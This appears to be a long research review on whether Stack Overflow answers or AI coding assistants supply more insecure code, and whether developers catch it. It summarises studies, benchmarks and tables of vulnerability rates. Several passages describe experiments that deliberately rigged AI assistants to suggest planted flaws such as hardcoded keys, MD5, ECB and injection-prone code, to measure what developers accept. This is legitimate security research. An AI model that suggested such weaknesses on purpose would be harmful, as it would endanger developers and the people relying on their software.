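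Corrections are subject to the same delay. Jallow, who wrote a doctoral thesis on how Stack Overflow code changes, points out that users revise posted snippets, sometimes to fix vulnerabilities, and that developers often reuse snippets without tracking them. Jallow and Bugiel (2024), in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, examined how this affects the security of open-source software. Someone who copied the old version doesn't benefit from a correction unless they return to the page. Public corrections are therefore a smaller advantage over a private chat with an AI assistant than they first appear. They also make past developers look more careless than they were, because a mistake now noted on the page may not have been noted when they copied the code.

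### What Google put first

Developers often reach the forum through a search engine, so search rankings determine what they see before votes or comments do. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) asked 192 developers to search for help with three encryption problems, such as creating a key. The top three results received 79% of the clicks. Those results had a 23% chance of including a Stack Overflow page whose top answer was insecure, and a 9% chance of including a secure page.

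The shortage of secure pages on Stack Overflow explains only part of this, because developers who came through Google were shown a higher share of insecure pages than the forum had on these problems. Of the forum's pages, 55% were insecure, compared with about 70% of those that reached Google's top ten.

In a second experiment, 218 developers wrote short Java programs to solve the same three problems. Some used Google's normal ranking, and the others used a version that moved secure Stack Overflow pages up and insecure ones down. With the normal ranking, 69% of the security-labeled Stack Overflow pages that appeared in the results were insecure, as were 84% of those that people opened. With the new ranking, 17% of those that appeared and about 33% of those that people opened were insecure.

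People in both groups opened insecure pages more often than they would have by choosing randomly among the results. The pages' position might explain this under the normal ranking, but the new ranking had moved insecure pages down. Perhaps those pages seemed more relevant or promised a simpler answer. The clicks don't show whether developers used the code, but they give no sign that developers screened out insecure pages before opening them.

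The new ranking helped people who searched a lot. Among participants who had it, those who searched more than the median solved an average of 1.9 of the three problems securely, while those who searched less solved 1.6. With the normal ranking, the average was about 1.6 regardless of how much people searched. Across all participants, having the new ranking made no significant difference to security. Participants chose how much to search, so those who searched more may have differed in other ways.

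Where the ranking worked, it reduced how much insecure code developers saw, so they needed no extra skill to avoid it. The researchers found no significant effect on security from being a professional developer or having a security background, which again does not support the idea that expertise determines what people catch. However, "a security background" can include many kinds of experience, much of it unrelated to choosing encryption settings.

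### Why people copied insecure code

In *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums* (2019), Bai, Akgul and Mazurek chose Stack Overflow answers that contained well-known cryptographic mistakes and looked for GitHub projects with matching code. They emailed the projects' developers without mentioning security. Of the more than 2,200 people they invited, 133 completed a survey and 15 of those also gave an interview.

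In the survey, 36 of 43 open-source developers who used security code from Stack Overflow described some way of checking it. Nineteen tried to understand how the code worked, 13 consulted other material such as articles or official documentation, and seven wrote tests or tried to break it. In the interviews about particular projects, 12 developers had used a forum for the project in question, but only four of them said they had considered security when deciding whether to use the code. None of the 15 interviewees said that anyone had told them about the weakness before.

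People who had copied insecure code from a forum described much the same checks as the AI users whom Klemmer and colleagues interviewed. This similarity weakens the case that people are more careful with AI, and it casts doubt on the suggestion by Ludden, Burton and Votipka that developers were less suspicious of forums. Because the forum users described these checks but had still copied insecure code, the suspicion AI users express in interviews is poor evidence that they catch more of it.

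When Bai and colleagues asked how the weakness got into their code, eight of the 15 said they had not made security a priority and four said they didn't know enough to judge it. One survey respondent said of forum code in general, "I try them out, if they work, I use them." These answers fit the view that developers care mainly about whether code works. Some people trusted their own skills too much, and others assumed that security was a job for a colleague or an outside service.

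Developers often left a weakness in place after learning about it. After the interviews, two developers repaired their code, one deleted the project and one closed his GitHub account. The other 11 changed nothing. Seven of the 15 had said that the weakness did not matter in their project, often because few people used it. One had used encryption only to generate an identifier for each subscriber to a program for cheating in games. He may have been making excuses, but some real weaknesses do little harm. A catch rate that counts every such case as a failure will make developers look worse at catching insecure code than they are.

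The researchers point out that the study had no comparison group. Everyone in it had a project with insecure code, so it can't show how many other developers read the same answers and rejected them, or what those developers did differently. Embarrassment may also have affected the replies. In the survey, 17 of 104 people said they rarely or never used forum code directly, even though the researchers had contacted them because their code matched a forum post. The researchers checked the matches by hand for all 15 interviewees and found them correct.

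### Warnings beside the code

Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, found that for 99.37% of the insecure encryption examples on Stack Overflow, the site also had a similar example that did the same job securely. Developers can therefore copy code without introducing a weakness, though choosing the right example is difficult. In some experiments on password storage, copying even made programs safer.

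The researchers built a modified version of the site to help with that choice. It scanned the encryption code in each post and, when it found an insecure example, displayed a warning with links to similar secure ones. Users who copied the insecure example anyway saw a reminder. The site's own search also ranked posts higher if they contained only secure code. Participants then worked on two common encryption tasks that developers often get wrong. Those with the modified site submitted significantly more secure solutions than a control group, and their code worked just as often.

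People copied snippets despite warnings in the comments, but a reader has to find a comment, understand it and then work out what to use instead. The modified site showed readers the warning directly and put a safer example one click away. Participants got the warnings, the suggested alternatives and the new search order together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The search order could have improved the results by showing people less insecure code, even if they were no better at catching it.

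If the warnings did contribute, many developers had been missing weaknesses because they didn't notice them, rather than because they didn't care. The software found the problem, so the developer only had to decide whether to act. An AI assistant could display the same kind of warning. The result doesn't raise the baseline for forums, though, because developers who used the ordinary site had to find the weaknesses themselves.

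### A forum with few new questions

By 2026 developers had almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), citing the site's public database, reports that new questions fell from a monthly peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026, or 0.7% of the peak.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
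| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

AI assistants can't account for the whole decline in questions. Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI. It fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Newcomers had complained for years about hostile moderation. The steepest fall came afterwards, with 92% fewer questions in 2025 than in 2022. The true decline is probably a little steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and older questions have had more time to be deleted.

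PPC Land points out that people can keep consulting the archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers after they stop adding to it. The old insecure answers are still there, and fewer people are likely to add warnings or correct the code. Companies have also trained AI models on the archive, so some developers may now get its code from an assistant, without the date or comments that appeared with it.

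The decline also makes the forum baseline hard to update. The experiments tested people who routinely used Stack Overflow, on tasks and security rules from before 2022. To repeat them alongside an AI assistant, researchers would have to ask many participants to go back to forums they have largely stopped using, and newer programmers may never have learned to check a thread's votes, dates and objections.

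## How often forums and AI models supply insecure code

Researchers can measure how often a source supplies insecure code by collecting code from it, testing that code for weaknesses and counting how much fails. They don't need to recruit developers. The result depends heavily on the questions they use, since a question about storing passwords offers more chances to write insecure code than one about sorting a list. To account for this, two studies collected forum users' answers and asked AI models the same questions.

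### The same Java questions for both sources

Hamer and colleagues started with the 1,429 security-related Java answers that Chen and colleagues had labelled. They retrieved 1,377 from Stack Overflow and extracted 3,739 snippets. They planned to scan these with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool. CodeQL required Java code that compiled, and only 216 snippets did. The researchers then sent the question behind each snippet to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and asked for a compilable answer. They kept the 108 pairs in which both snippets compiled.

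| Measure | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets scanned | 108 | 108 |
| Snippets with at least one flagged weakness | 87 (81%) | 83 (77%) |
| Flagged weaknesses in total | 248 | 302 |
| Types of weakness (CWEs) | 19 | 22 |

The paper reports that ChatGPT produced 20% fewer weaknesses than the forum, but the difference of 54 is 18% of the forum's 302. The researchers seem to have divided by the average of the two totals, which gives 20%. The same method reproduces their figure for the difference in CWE types. One sentence in the conclusion also mistakenly states that ChatGPT produced more weaknesses than the forum.

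The second row of the table shows how often each source supplied insecure code, and ChatGPT did slightly worse. The researchers' reported overlap implies that CodeQL flagged both snippets in about 75 pairs, only ChatGPT's in 12 and only the forum's in 8. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The gap in total weaknesses is statistically significant only in a test that treats every weakness as a separate event, even though a single forum snippet had 24 of them. When the researchers compared the number of weaknesses pair by pair, they found no significant difference.

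ChatGPT and forum users often made different mistakes, even when both snippets in a pair had problems. ChatGPT wrote passwords or keys directly into the code 36 times, compared with 20 times for forum users. Only forum users mishandled the starting value of a random number generator, which they did 16 times.

CodeQL's counts include some code that is not insecure in the sense used here, because the researchers ran its code-quality rules as well as its security rules. The totals for ChatGPT and the forum each include 13 cases of code that never runs. The comparison of CWE types is even less precise, because one rule can count towards several types. For example, weak hashing and risky cryptography have identical counts (95 each for ChatGPT, 122 each for the forum) because the same rules detect both.

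The study supports only a narrow conclusion, that on hard questions an AI model from 2023 and forum users from 2008 to 2017 supplied insecure code about equally often. The four-fifths figure in the table does not describe all code from either source, because every question was about security. Hamer and colleagues describe their sample as an upper bound for the forum. The requirement that code compile also removed most of the forum's answers, which are often fragments.

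### What scanners miss

Static analysis tools look for known patterns, so they miss weaknesses that fit none of their rules. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from earlier benchmark research. In code that GitHub Copilot had written for tasks with a known risk, the static analysis tool CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people who read the same code found it in 74%.

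Scanners also disagree with each other. In *RiskyPy* (2026), researchers ran two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, on the same Python programs from two AI models. Bandit flagged nothing in 10% of one model's programs and 5% of the other's, while Semgrep flagged nothing in 33% and 35%. The measured rate of insecure code therefore depends partly on the scanner. A comparison between two sources is more robust if the scanner misses about the same share of weaknesses in each. But in Hamer and colleagues' study, code from the two sources contained different mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that the scanner misses similar shares.

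### New C questions for newer models

Lee, Ju and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with more recent models in *Human vs AI*. They took 113 Stack Overflow questions about C, all posted after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each question three times and compared the responses with the first version of each accepted human answer.

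They then looked for functions that are dangerous when misused. One is strcpy, which copies text into a space in memory without checking that it fits, so an attacker can supply text that is too long and overwrite the memory that follows. They used three scanners to check whether each use was dangerous. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

| Source | Risky functions per answer | Share of uses flagged | Flagged uses per answer | Flagged uses per 1,000 lines |
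|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.50 | 54% | 0.27 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 2.71 | 34% | 0.93 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.39 | 42% | 1.00 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.92 | 44% | 0.85 | 12 |

The comparison between models and people depends on which column is used. The models handled each risky function more safely than people did, yet their answers contained more than three times as many flagged uses, and the rates per line of code were nearly equal. The models' answers had more flagged uses because they were longer, at roughly 70 to 95 lines compared with 27. Part of that difference in length comes from the experiment, because the researchers asked the models for a complete program, while a person answering on a forum may post only the lines that need changing. But developers do get complete programs from assistants, and the extra lines contain additional weaknesses. None of the columns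 gives the share of answers that were insecure, because Lee and colleagues don't report how many answers contained at least one flagged use.

The researchers also asked GPT-5 to make its code safer, either with a general request to avoid vulnerabilities or with advice about a particular function. For each of 13 functions, they counted the files in which scanners flagged its use. The counts totalled 143 before the requests and 65 afterwards. The count fell from nine files to two for strcpy, which has safer replacements, but only from 13 to 12 for read, which has no obvious replacement. The real improvement may be smaller than the drop in these counts, because replacing a function with one that the scanners don't flag lowers the count whether or not the new code is safe.

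### Current models

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote in their tests were vulnerable. This is the best-known figure in the debate, but they built their tasks around high-risk weaknesses, so it does not estimate the rate in ordinary programming. It also describes one of the first AI assistants and is now mainly of historical interest.

The most widely quoted newer figures come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning and profits when companies worry about AI code. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do, and Veracode's own scanner grades the result (*Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, 2026). The prompts don't mention security. The best of the new models, GPT-5.5, had a pass rate of 68%, while the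 average across the more than 100 models Veracode has tested was 56%.

The pass rates behind this average vary widely by type of weakness. Veracode reports 87% for cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, but only 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. In cross-site scripting, a web page displays a visitor's text without making it harmless, so the text can run as code in someone else's browser. In log injection, an attacker uses line breaks to forge entries in a program's records. The average therefore depends on which weaknesses are tested, and would be about 85% for the first two alone and about 14% for the other two.

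Veracode repeated the test in October with 18 models. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the average rose to 62%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. The rates for SQL injection and cryptography barely moved and cross-site scripting rose only to 18%, so by elimination most of the gain came from log injection. The best score has hardly changed in a year, since *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (Watson, 2025) reports that GPT-5 Mini had already reached 72% on Veracode's test in November 2025.

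Academic researchers increasingly run the code and attack it, which avoids the weaknesses of scanners and shows whether the code works. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 380,800 programs from 32 models this way, using CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short functions. Newer models wrote more secure code than their predecessors in all seven model families. Among the latest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but did not withstand the attack ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, some new models made mistakes that earlier ones in the same family had avoided.

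Part of the risk came from the programming tools rather than the models. In one group of tasks, which involved checking the signature on a login token, 73% of the working programs written in Go were insecure across all the models, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to specify which signature method to accept before it will read a token, so the models almost always specified one.

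Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents a much harder test in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. For each of 150 vulnerabilities in real software, they removed the affected function, file or larger section and asked the agents to rebuild it from a description that didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded. Five of the six agents produced working code in about 90% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25%.

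One agent, Kimi-K3, had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed an obscure bug, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. But it failed all four security tests because it used the default setting of a file-reading library, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the library's safe setting. A developer would not have noticed the difference from the program's ordinary behaviour.

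Commercial tests with real projects give similar results. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test by Ilya Kabanov that the security company Checkmarx funded. Endor Labs, another security company, extends an academic benchmark of 200 tasks, and Compagna (2026) reports the company's September results for two newer models.

| Source | Model | Working code | Working and secure code |
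|---|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| Lagonsin | Four models, including GPT-5.5 | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| Compagna | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87% | 37% |
| Compagna | GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 34% |
| Compagna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 20% |
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 25% |

Models are improving quickly on these harder tests. On the Endor Labs test, GPT-5.4 wrote secure code for 17% of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra did so for twice as many in September. But the rate of insecure code depends more on the tasks than on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but insecure code in 13% of its attempts on CWEval and in 64% of its attempts on the tasks Wu and colleagues used.

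The low scores also don't show that agents write less secure code than people. Wu and colleagues built every task from a vulnerability in a real project, favouring the most complicated ones, so the original human code would fail every task. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each agent and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, much as developers did when they copied insecure snippets from forums.

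Wu and colleagues repeated the test with four agents after adding one sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 25% to 46%, and two other agents gained about 16 percentage points each, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The agents still failed most of the tasks. Scores stayed very low on the few tasks where the program had to withhold sensitive information, probably because an agent can't infer which data is sensitive from a description of what the code should do. This is a different problem from ignorance of security. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), how well a model finds and repairs vulnerabilities is separate from how securely it writes code.

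None of these newer benchmarks includes forum answers. Estimates of how much forum code is insecure also vary with the sample: 30% of security snippets for Android, 45% of the Java answers Chen and colleagues studied, and 77% of those Hamer and colleagues scanned. The ranges for forums and models overlap so much that neither is clearly safer per piece of code. If AI assistants do cause more insecure code to reach users, it is more likely because people take more code from them or check it less.

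### Warnings that nobody asked for

A forum or an AI assistant can also supply a warning with insecure code. On a forum, the warning depends on other users, whose comments may arrive late or stay hidden. An assistant can put the warning in its reply, where the developer will see it immediately.

Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, tested how often three chat models warn about insecure code in users' questions. They searched Stack Overflow for Python and JavaScript questions that contained insecure code but didn't mention security. CodeQL flagged 4,935, from which the researchers chose 300, half of which had an answer or comment pointing out the security problem. They sent all 300 questions to each model.

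| Model | Forum users had warned (150 questions) | Nobody had warned (150 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3 | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3 | 22% | 12% |

One developer asked why stray characters appeared at the end of some web addresses. His code also turned off the check on the server's certificate, much like the snippet that turned up in many Android apps. All three models explained the stray characters, but none mentioned the certificate.

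The researchers selected 150 questions because forum users had given a warning and another 150 because they hadn't, so the first column doesn't show that forum users are better at giving warnings. Estimating how often they give warnings would require a count across all 4,935 questions, which the researchers don't report.

The difference between the columns is also hard to interpret. The models may have learned from the forum's own warnings during training, or forum users may have noticed the more obvious weaknesses. The researchers also renamed variables and made other changes to the code in the second group so that the models would be less likely to recognise it, and these changes may have made the weaknesses harder to spot.

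The experiment concerns weaknesses in the asker's code, but someone copying from a forum needs warnings about the code in the answers. The asker's code and the answer overlap more with an assistant, which often fixes one problem in the asker's program and returns the rest unchanged. All three models are more than two years old, and current models may give warnings more often.

When the models did give a warning, they were more likely than forum users to explain the cause of the weakness, how an attacker could exploit it and how to fix it. Sajadi and colleagues also examined 102 technical conversations with ChatGPT that involved security, from a collection that developers had shared publicly by October 2023. ChatGPT brought up security first in 69 of them, more often with a general reminder than with advice about the code at hand. Users responded to the point in 14 of those 69, though others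 may have fixed their code without saying so.

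## Experiments on whether developers catch insecure AI suggestions

In two experiments, researchers set up an AI assistant to suggest code with known security flaws and recorded who accepted it. Several other experiments compared finished programs that people wrote with and without AI, which is a less direct test of whether developers catch insecure suggestions.

### An assistant that suggested MD5

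Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the study's four conditions, developers had an assistant resembling ChatGPT that the researchers had set up to suggest MD5. The study also tested three ways of helping developers: prompting them to consider security, warning them about insecure AI suggestions, and pointing them to password guidelines from NIST and OWASP.

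The help made developers more aware of security, but Serafini and colleagues found that 32% of those who received a notice about insecure AI recommendations still accepted weak code. These developers mistakenly thought the code was secure and often said they were confident in their choice.

At most 68% of these developers caught the flaw, even with a notice that users of ordinary assistants rarely get. The figure is also imprecise. The 76 participants were split across four conditions, or about 19 in each, so the remaining 32% could be as few as six people. With a group that small, the true value of that 32% share could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to more than half.

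People who accepted the code despite a notice may have shown automation bias, or they may not have known about MD5's weaknesses. Comparing them with people who found the same MD5 code on a forum would help separate these explanations.

### A chat tool, a completion tool or neither

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) describes an experiment with more planted flaws and a group of developers who had no AI tool. The researchers recruited 30 professionals from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten used a chat tool, which writes code from a description in English. Another ten used a completion tool, which suggests how to finish the line a developer is typing. The other ten searched the web. The researchers had rigged both AI tools, using a small open model called CodeGen, and did not tell participants.

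Everyone had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up the internet address of a domain name. The rigged tools suggested four weaknesses:

- An encryption key written into the program, so that anyone who reads the code can decrypt the data.
- An encryption mode called ECB, which turns identical blocks of data into identical output and so reveals patterns.
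- A database command open to SQL injection.
- An address lookup that passes the user's text to the computer's command line, where an attacker can add commands of his own.

The table shows how many developers in each group submitted code with each weakness. The numbers in brackets count those who took the weakness from the tool's suggestion. One person without a tool failed the encryption task.

| Weakness | Chat tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
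|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Users of the chat tool accepted 33 of the 40 planted flaws. Counting all seven refusals as catches gives a rate of 18%, which overstates how often they caught a flaw. Three of the refusals came from one developer who wasn't sure the tool's code would work, and who then wrote a fixed key of his own. Another came from a developer who never consulted the tool for that task.

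That leaves three apparent repairs. One developer replaced the weak encryption mode but kept the fixed key. A security expert made the database command safe and added a filter to the address lookup. Oh and colleagues counted the filter as secure, but the version they print blocks only two characters and would let through a semicolon, which also separates commands.

Most users of the chat tool typed a short request, skimmed the result and checked its logic. Four of them weren't confident they understood the code, so they pasted it in and checked whether it did what the task required. That kind of test would not reveal any of the planted weaknesses.

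Users of the completion tool accepted only 13 planted flaws, but they weren't necessarily more careful. Most began by copying code from the web, so they often never saw the tool's insecure suggestion. When they did, some accepted it without much thought. One security expert had chosen a sound encryption mode but accepted the tool's weak one while trying to fix an unrelated error. He said afterwards that he was too rushed to make sure the code was secure.

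The group without AI did much better on encryption and the address lookup, but this is weak evidence of their ability to catch flaws because they had better code to start from. Four of them used the same web page, whose example had a random key and a secure encryption mode. Two others chose that mode because the official documentation recommended it. Eight wrote a safe address lookup because the function they used is safe by default, and none of them had considered the setting that makes it unsafe.

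The SQL results support this reading. Nine of the ten developers without AI wrote a database command vulnerable to injection, the same number as with the chat tool. The tenth told interviewers he had made the code secure by accident while removing errors. The developers without AI should have done far better if people easily spotted SQL injection in their own code or code from the web and missed it only in AI suggestions.

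Survey answers about trust in the tools did not match behaviour in the experiment. Before the experiment, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, nearly all of them students, though most had worked as paid programmers. Of those who rated chat tools, 12% said they often trusted the code, compared with 51% of those who rated completion tools who said they often or always did. In the experiment, which involved different people, the chat tool's users accepted far more flaws than the completion tool's users. They relied on the chat tool for their first draft, which may have mattered more than how much they trusted it.

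The survey also tested whether respondents could recognise a weakness when asked to find one. Of those shown two insecure snippets, 41% identified a mistake in handling an encryption key, 19% identified one in the encryption itself, and only 8% found both. Such low recognition would limit how many weaknesses developers catch, even if they checked every suggestion.

Security knowledge didn't guarantee that developers caught insecure suggestions either. Twelve of the 30 professionals worked mainly in cybersecurity, and they handled the rigged tools no better overall than the others. With the completion tool, one of four experts wrote a safe address lookup, compared with four of the six other developers. Most experts already knew about the weaknesses when interviewers raised them afterwards, so the problem was that they hadn't checked for them. Developers might check more carefully on real projects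 than in a short exercise that paid $12.

### Early studies of finished code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), the best-known comparison of finished code, found that AI users wrote less secure programs. The study had 47 participants, 85% of them students. Of these, 33 had an assistant based on Codex (codex-davinci-002), an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 worked without AI. Both groups could use the web. The table shows the share of each group whose answers were secure, counting some that didn't work properly.

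| Task | Language | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36% of AI users wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without AI. The assistant often suggested code that inserted user input directly into the database command, and participants copied it.

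On the folder task, one participant asked the assistant for code that would refuse any file outside the permitted folder. The assistant wrote a check that looked only at the start of the file's path. An attacker can pass that check with a path that starts in the permitted folder and then uses ".." to leave it. The participant didn't recognise that the check was incomplete and accepted the code, despite having thought to ask for this protection.

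Among the AI users, 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. The authors suggest that people without AI were more likely to find the right approach to the folder task while searching the web.

The statistics are weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The group without AI had only 14 people, so the 7% whose code was vulnerable to SQL injection was one person. Perry and colleagues found significant differences on several individual tasks. But when they combined all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the assistant had no effect) was 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

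*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, found almost no harm. The researchers asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C and gave half of them an assistant based on code-cushman-001, a less powerful version of Codex. Students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without it.

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), Asare, Nagappan and Asokan found signs that GitHub Copilot can help developers write more secure code. They gave 25 students and professionals two problems in C, an easier one about signing users in and a harder one about processing transactions. Copilot made no major difference to security on the easier problem, but its users tended to score higher for security on the harder one. The researchers suspect that people without Copilot focused so much on finding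 a solution that they neglected security. Each group had only about a dozen people, so chance could also explain the result.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different languages and tasks. *Lost at C* and the Copilot study used only C, and Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one C task. They found harm on Python and JavaScript tasks where a single choice of library or command determined whether the code was secure.

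In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, a later piece about his study, Sandoval (2026) points out that C causes so many mistakes, with or without AI, that they can hide a difference between groups. He adds that the answer could be the opposite for web software, where injection is a common weakness. The models' abilities don't explain the conflict in any simple way, since the more powerful version of Codex was associated with less secure code.

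All three studies used assistants that are now several generations old. They show how people used tools that often wrote insecure code and often failed to write working code. Their estimates of harm don't apply in 2026.

### Better password storage with Gemini

The largest experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), found a modest improvement that may be due to chance. The researchers hired 159 freelancers through the job site Upwork and assigned 53 to work without AI, 53 to use the free version of Google's Gemini, and 53 to use the paid version, Gemini Advanced. They asked everyone to complete a small Python web application in which users register, log in and manage a list of links, and to pay attention to security.

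The researchers gave each working program one point for each of five weaknesses it avoided. They read the code themselves and used two scanners to check their findings. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. None of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference between paid Gemini and no AI came close, with a p-value of 0.025 before the correction and 0.065 after.

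The result is weak evidence that Gemini helped. It is somewhat stronger evidence that Gemini did no great harm, because the study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects and both AI groups scored higher than the group without AI.

The average also hides large differences between weaknesses:

| Share of working programs with the weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
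| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of users' input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Insecure password storage was about half as common with Gemini. If Gemini had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly once in a hundred experiments. This is the clearest benefit in the study, though it deserves some caution because it is the largest of five gaps. It accounts for nearly all of the free version's advantage in the average score and almost half of the paid version's.

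Vulnerability to cross-site request forgery (CSRF) hardly changed. In this attack, a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request to another site, for example to delete the visitor's links. The usual defence is a secret value in each form that the attacker's page can't know. Only four participants in the entire study mentioned protecting against CSRF, whereas 19 mentioned SQL injection. Gemini seems to have helped most with the weaknesses developers already knew to ask about.

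In the study by Perry and colleagues, AI users wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection far more often than participants without AI, but in this study they did so less often. The simplest explanation is that Gemini suggested safer database code than Codex had, which could account for the change even if developers were no better at catching insecure suggestions.

Some participants commented on how they judged Gemini's code. One said they knew enough about password storage to notice that Gemini's first answers would have stored passwords as plain text. Another said they trusted the code because they knew too little about security to spot a weakness in it. A third changed a piece of Gemini's database code, thinking it was wrong, and then discovered that Gemini had been right. An experiment that counts only missed flaws would not record this kind of false alarm. Participants reported adopting a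 little over half of Gemini's suggestions, but they did not report how many of the rejected ones were insecure.

Programming experience helped slightly. In the main results table, about five extra years raised the odds of avoiding a weakness by 23%, though the text of the paper gives 43%. Security experience had no significant effect. Among people working without AI, those with and without security experience scored the same, about 1.8. Among those using paid Gemini, people without security experience averaged 2.68 and people with it averaged 2.00. The subgroups had only 19 to 31 people, so this difference may be due to chance. It could also mean that people without security experience left more of the security code to Gemini, or asked it more questions, while experienced people overrode its suggestions.

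The comparison has two other weaknesses. Jost and colleagues relied on participants to report which tools they had used, and excluded 30 who admitted breaking the rules. They also scored only the 138 programs that worked. Twelve people with free Gemini failed to produce a working program, compared with six without AI and three with paid Gemini, so the groups they compared were no longer fully randomized.

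### Twice as many working programs, all of them insecure

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, set harder tasks and recorded what people did. They hired 44 professional developers and asked each to complete two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. Half used Copilot for the first task and half for the second. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Everyone was told that the researchers would judge the code's security.

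In one task, participants had to set up an encrypted connection to a server. In the other, they had to let an application read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a system for granting access without sharing a password. Each cell in the table gives the number of developers out of 22.

| Result | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Connection: working code | 22 | 22 |
| Connection: outdated or unspecified version of the encryption standard | 18 | 19 |
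| Connection: accepts any certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Connection: doesn't check the server's name | 22 | 22 |
| OAuth: working code | 20 | 10 |

No program was fully secure in either condition. Every OAuth program the researchers analysed kept the application's secret key in the code or in an unencrypted file, and lacked two standard protections against hijacked logins. When everyone fails, an experiment can't show whether AI makes people more or less likely to catch a flaw. Comparing individual weaknesses is more informative, but Copilot's advantage on them was only one or two people.

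Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs from 10 to 20 and cut the average time to produce one from 62 minutes to 23. All the working programs were insecure, with or without Copilot, so the number of insecure ones also doubled, which a comparison of percentages would not show. Some of the developers who didn't produce a working program would presumably have finished with more time, and their programs would probably have been insecure too.

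Very few developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. Of the seven who did, five had copied the wording of the task. The other two raised it deliberately, with different results.

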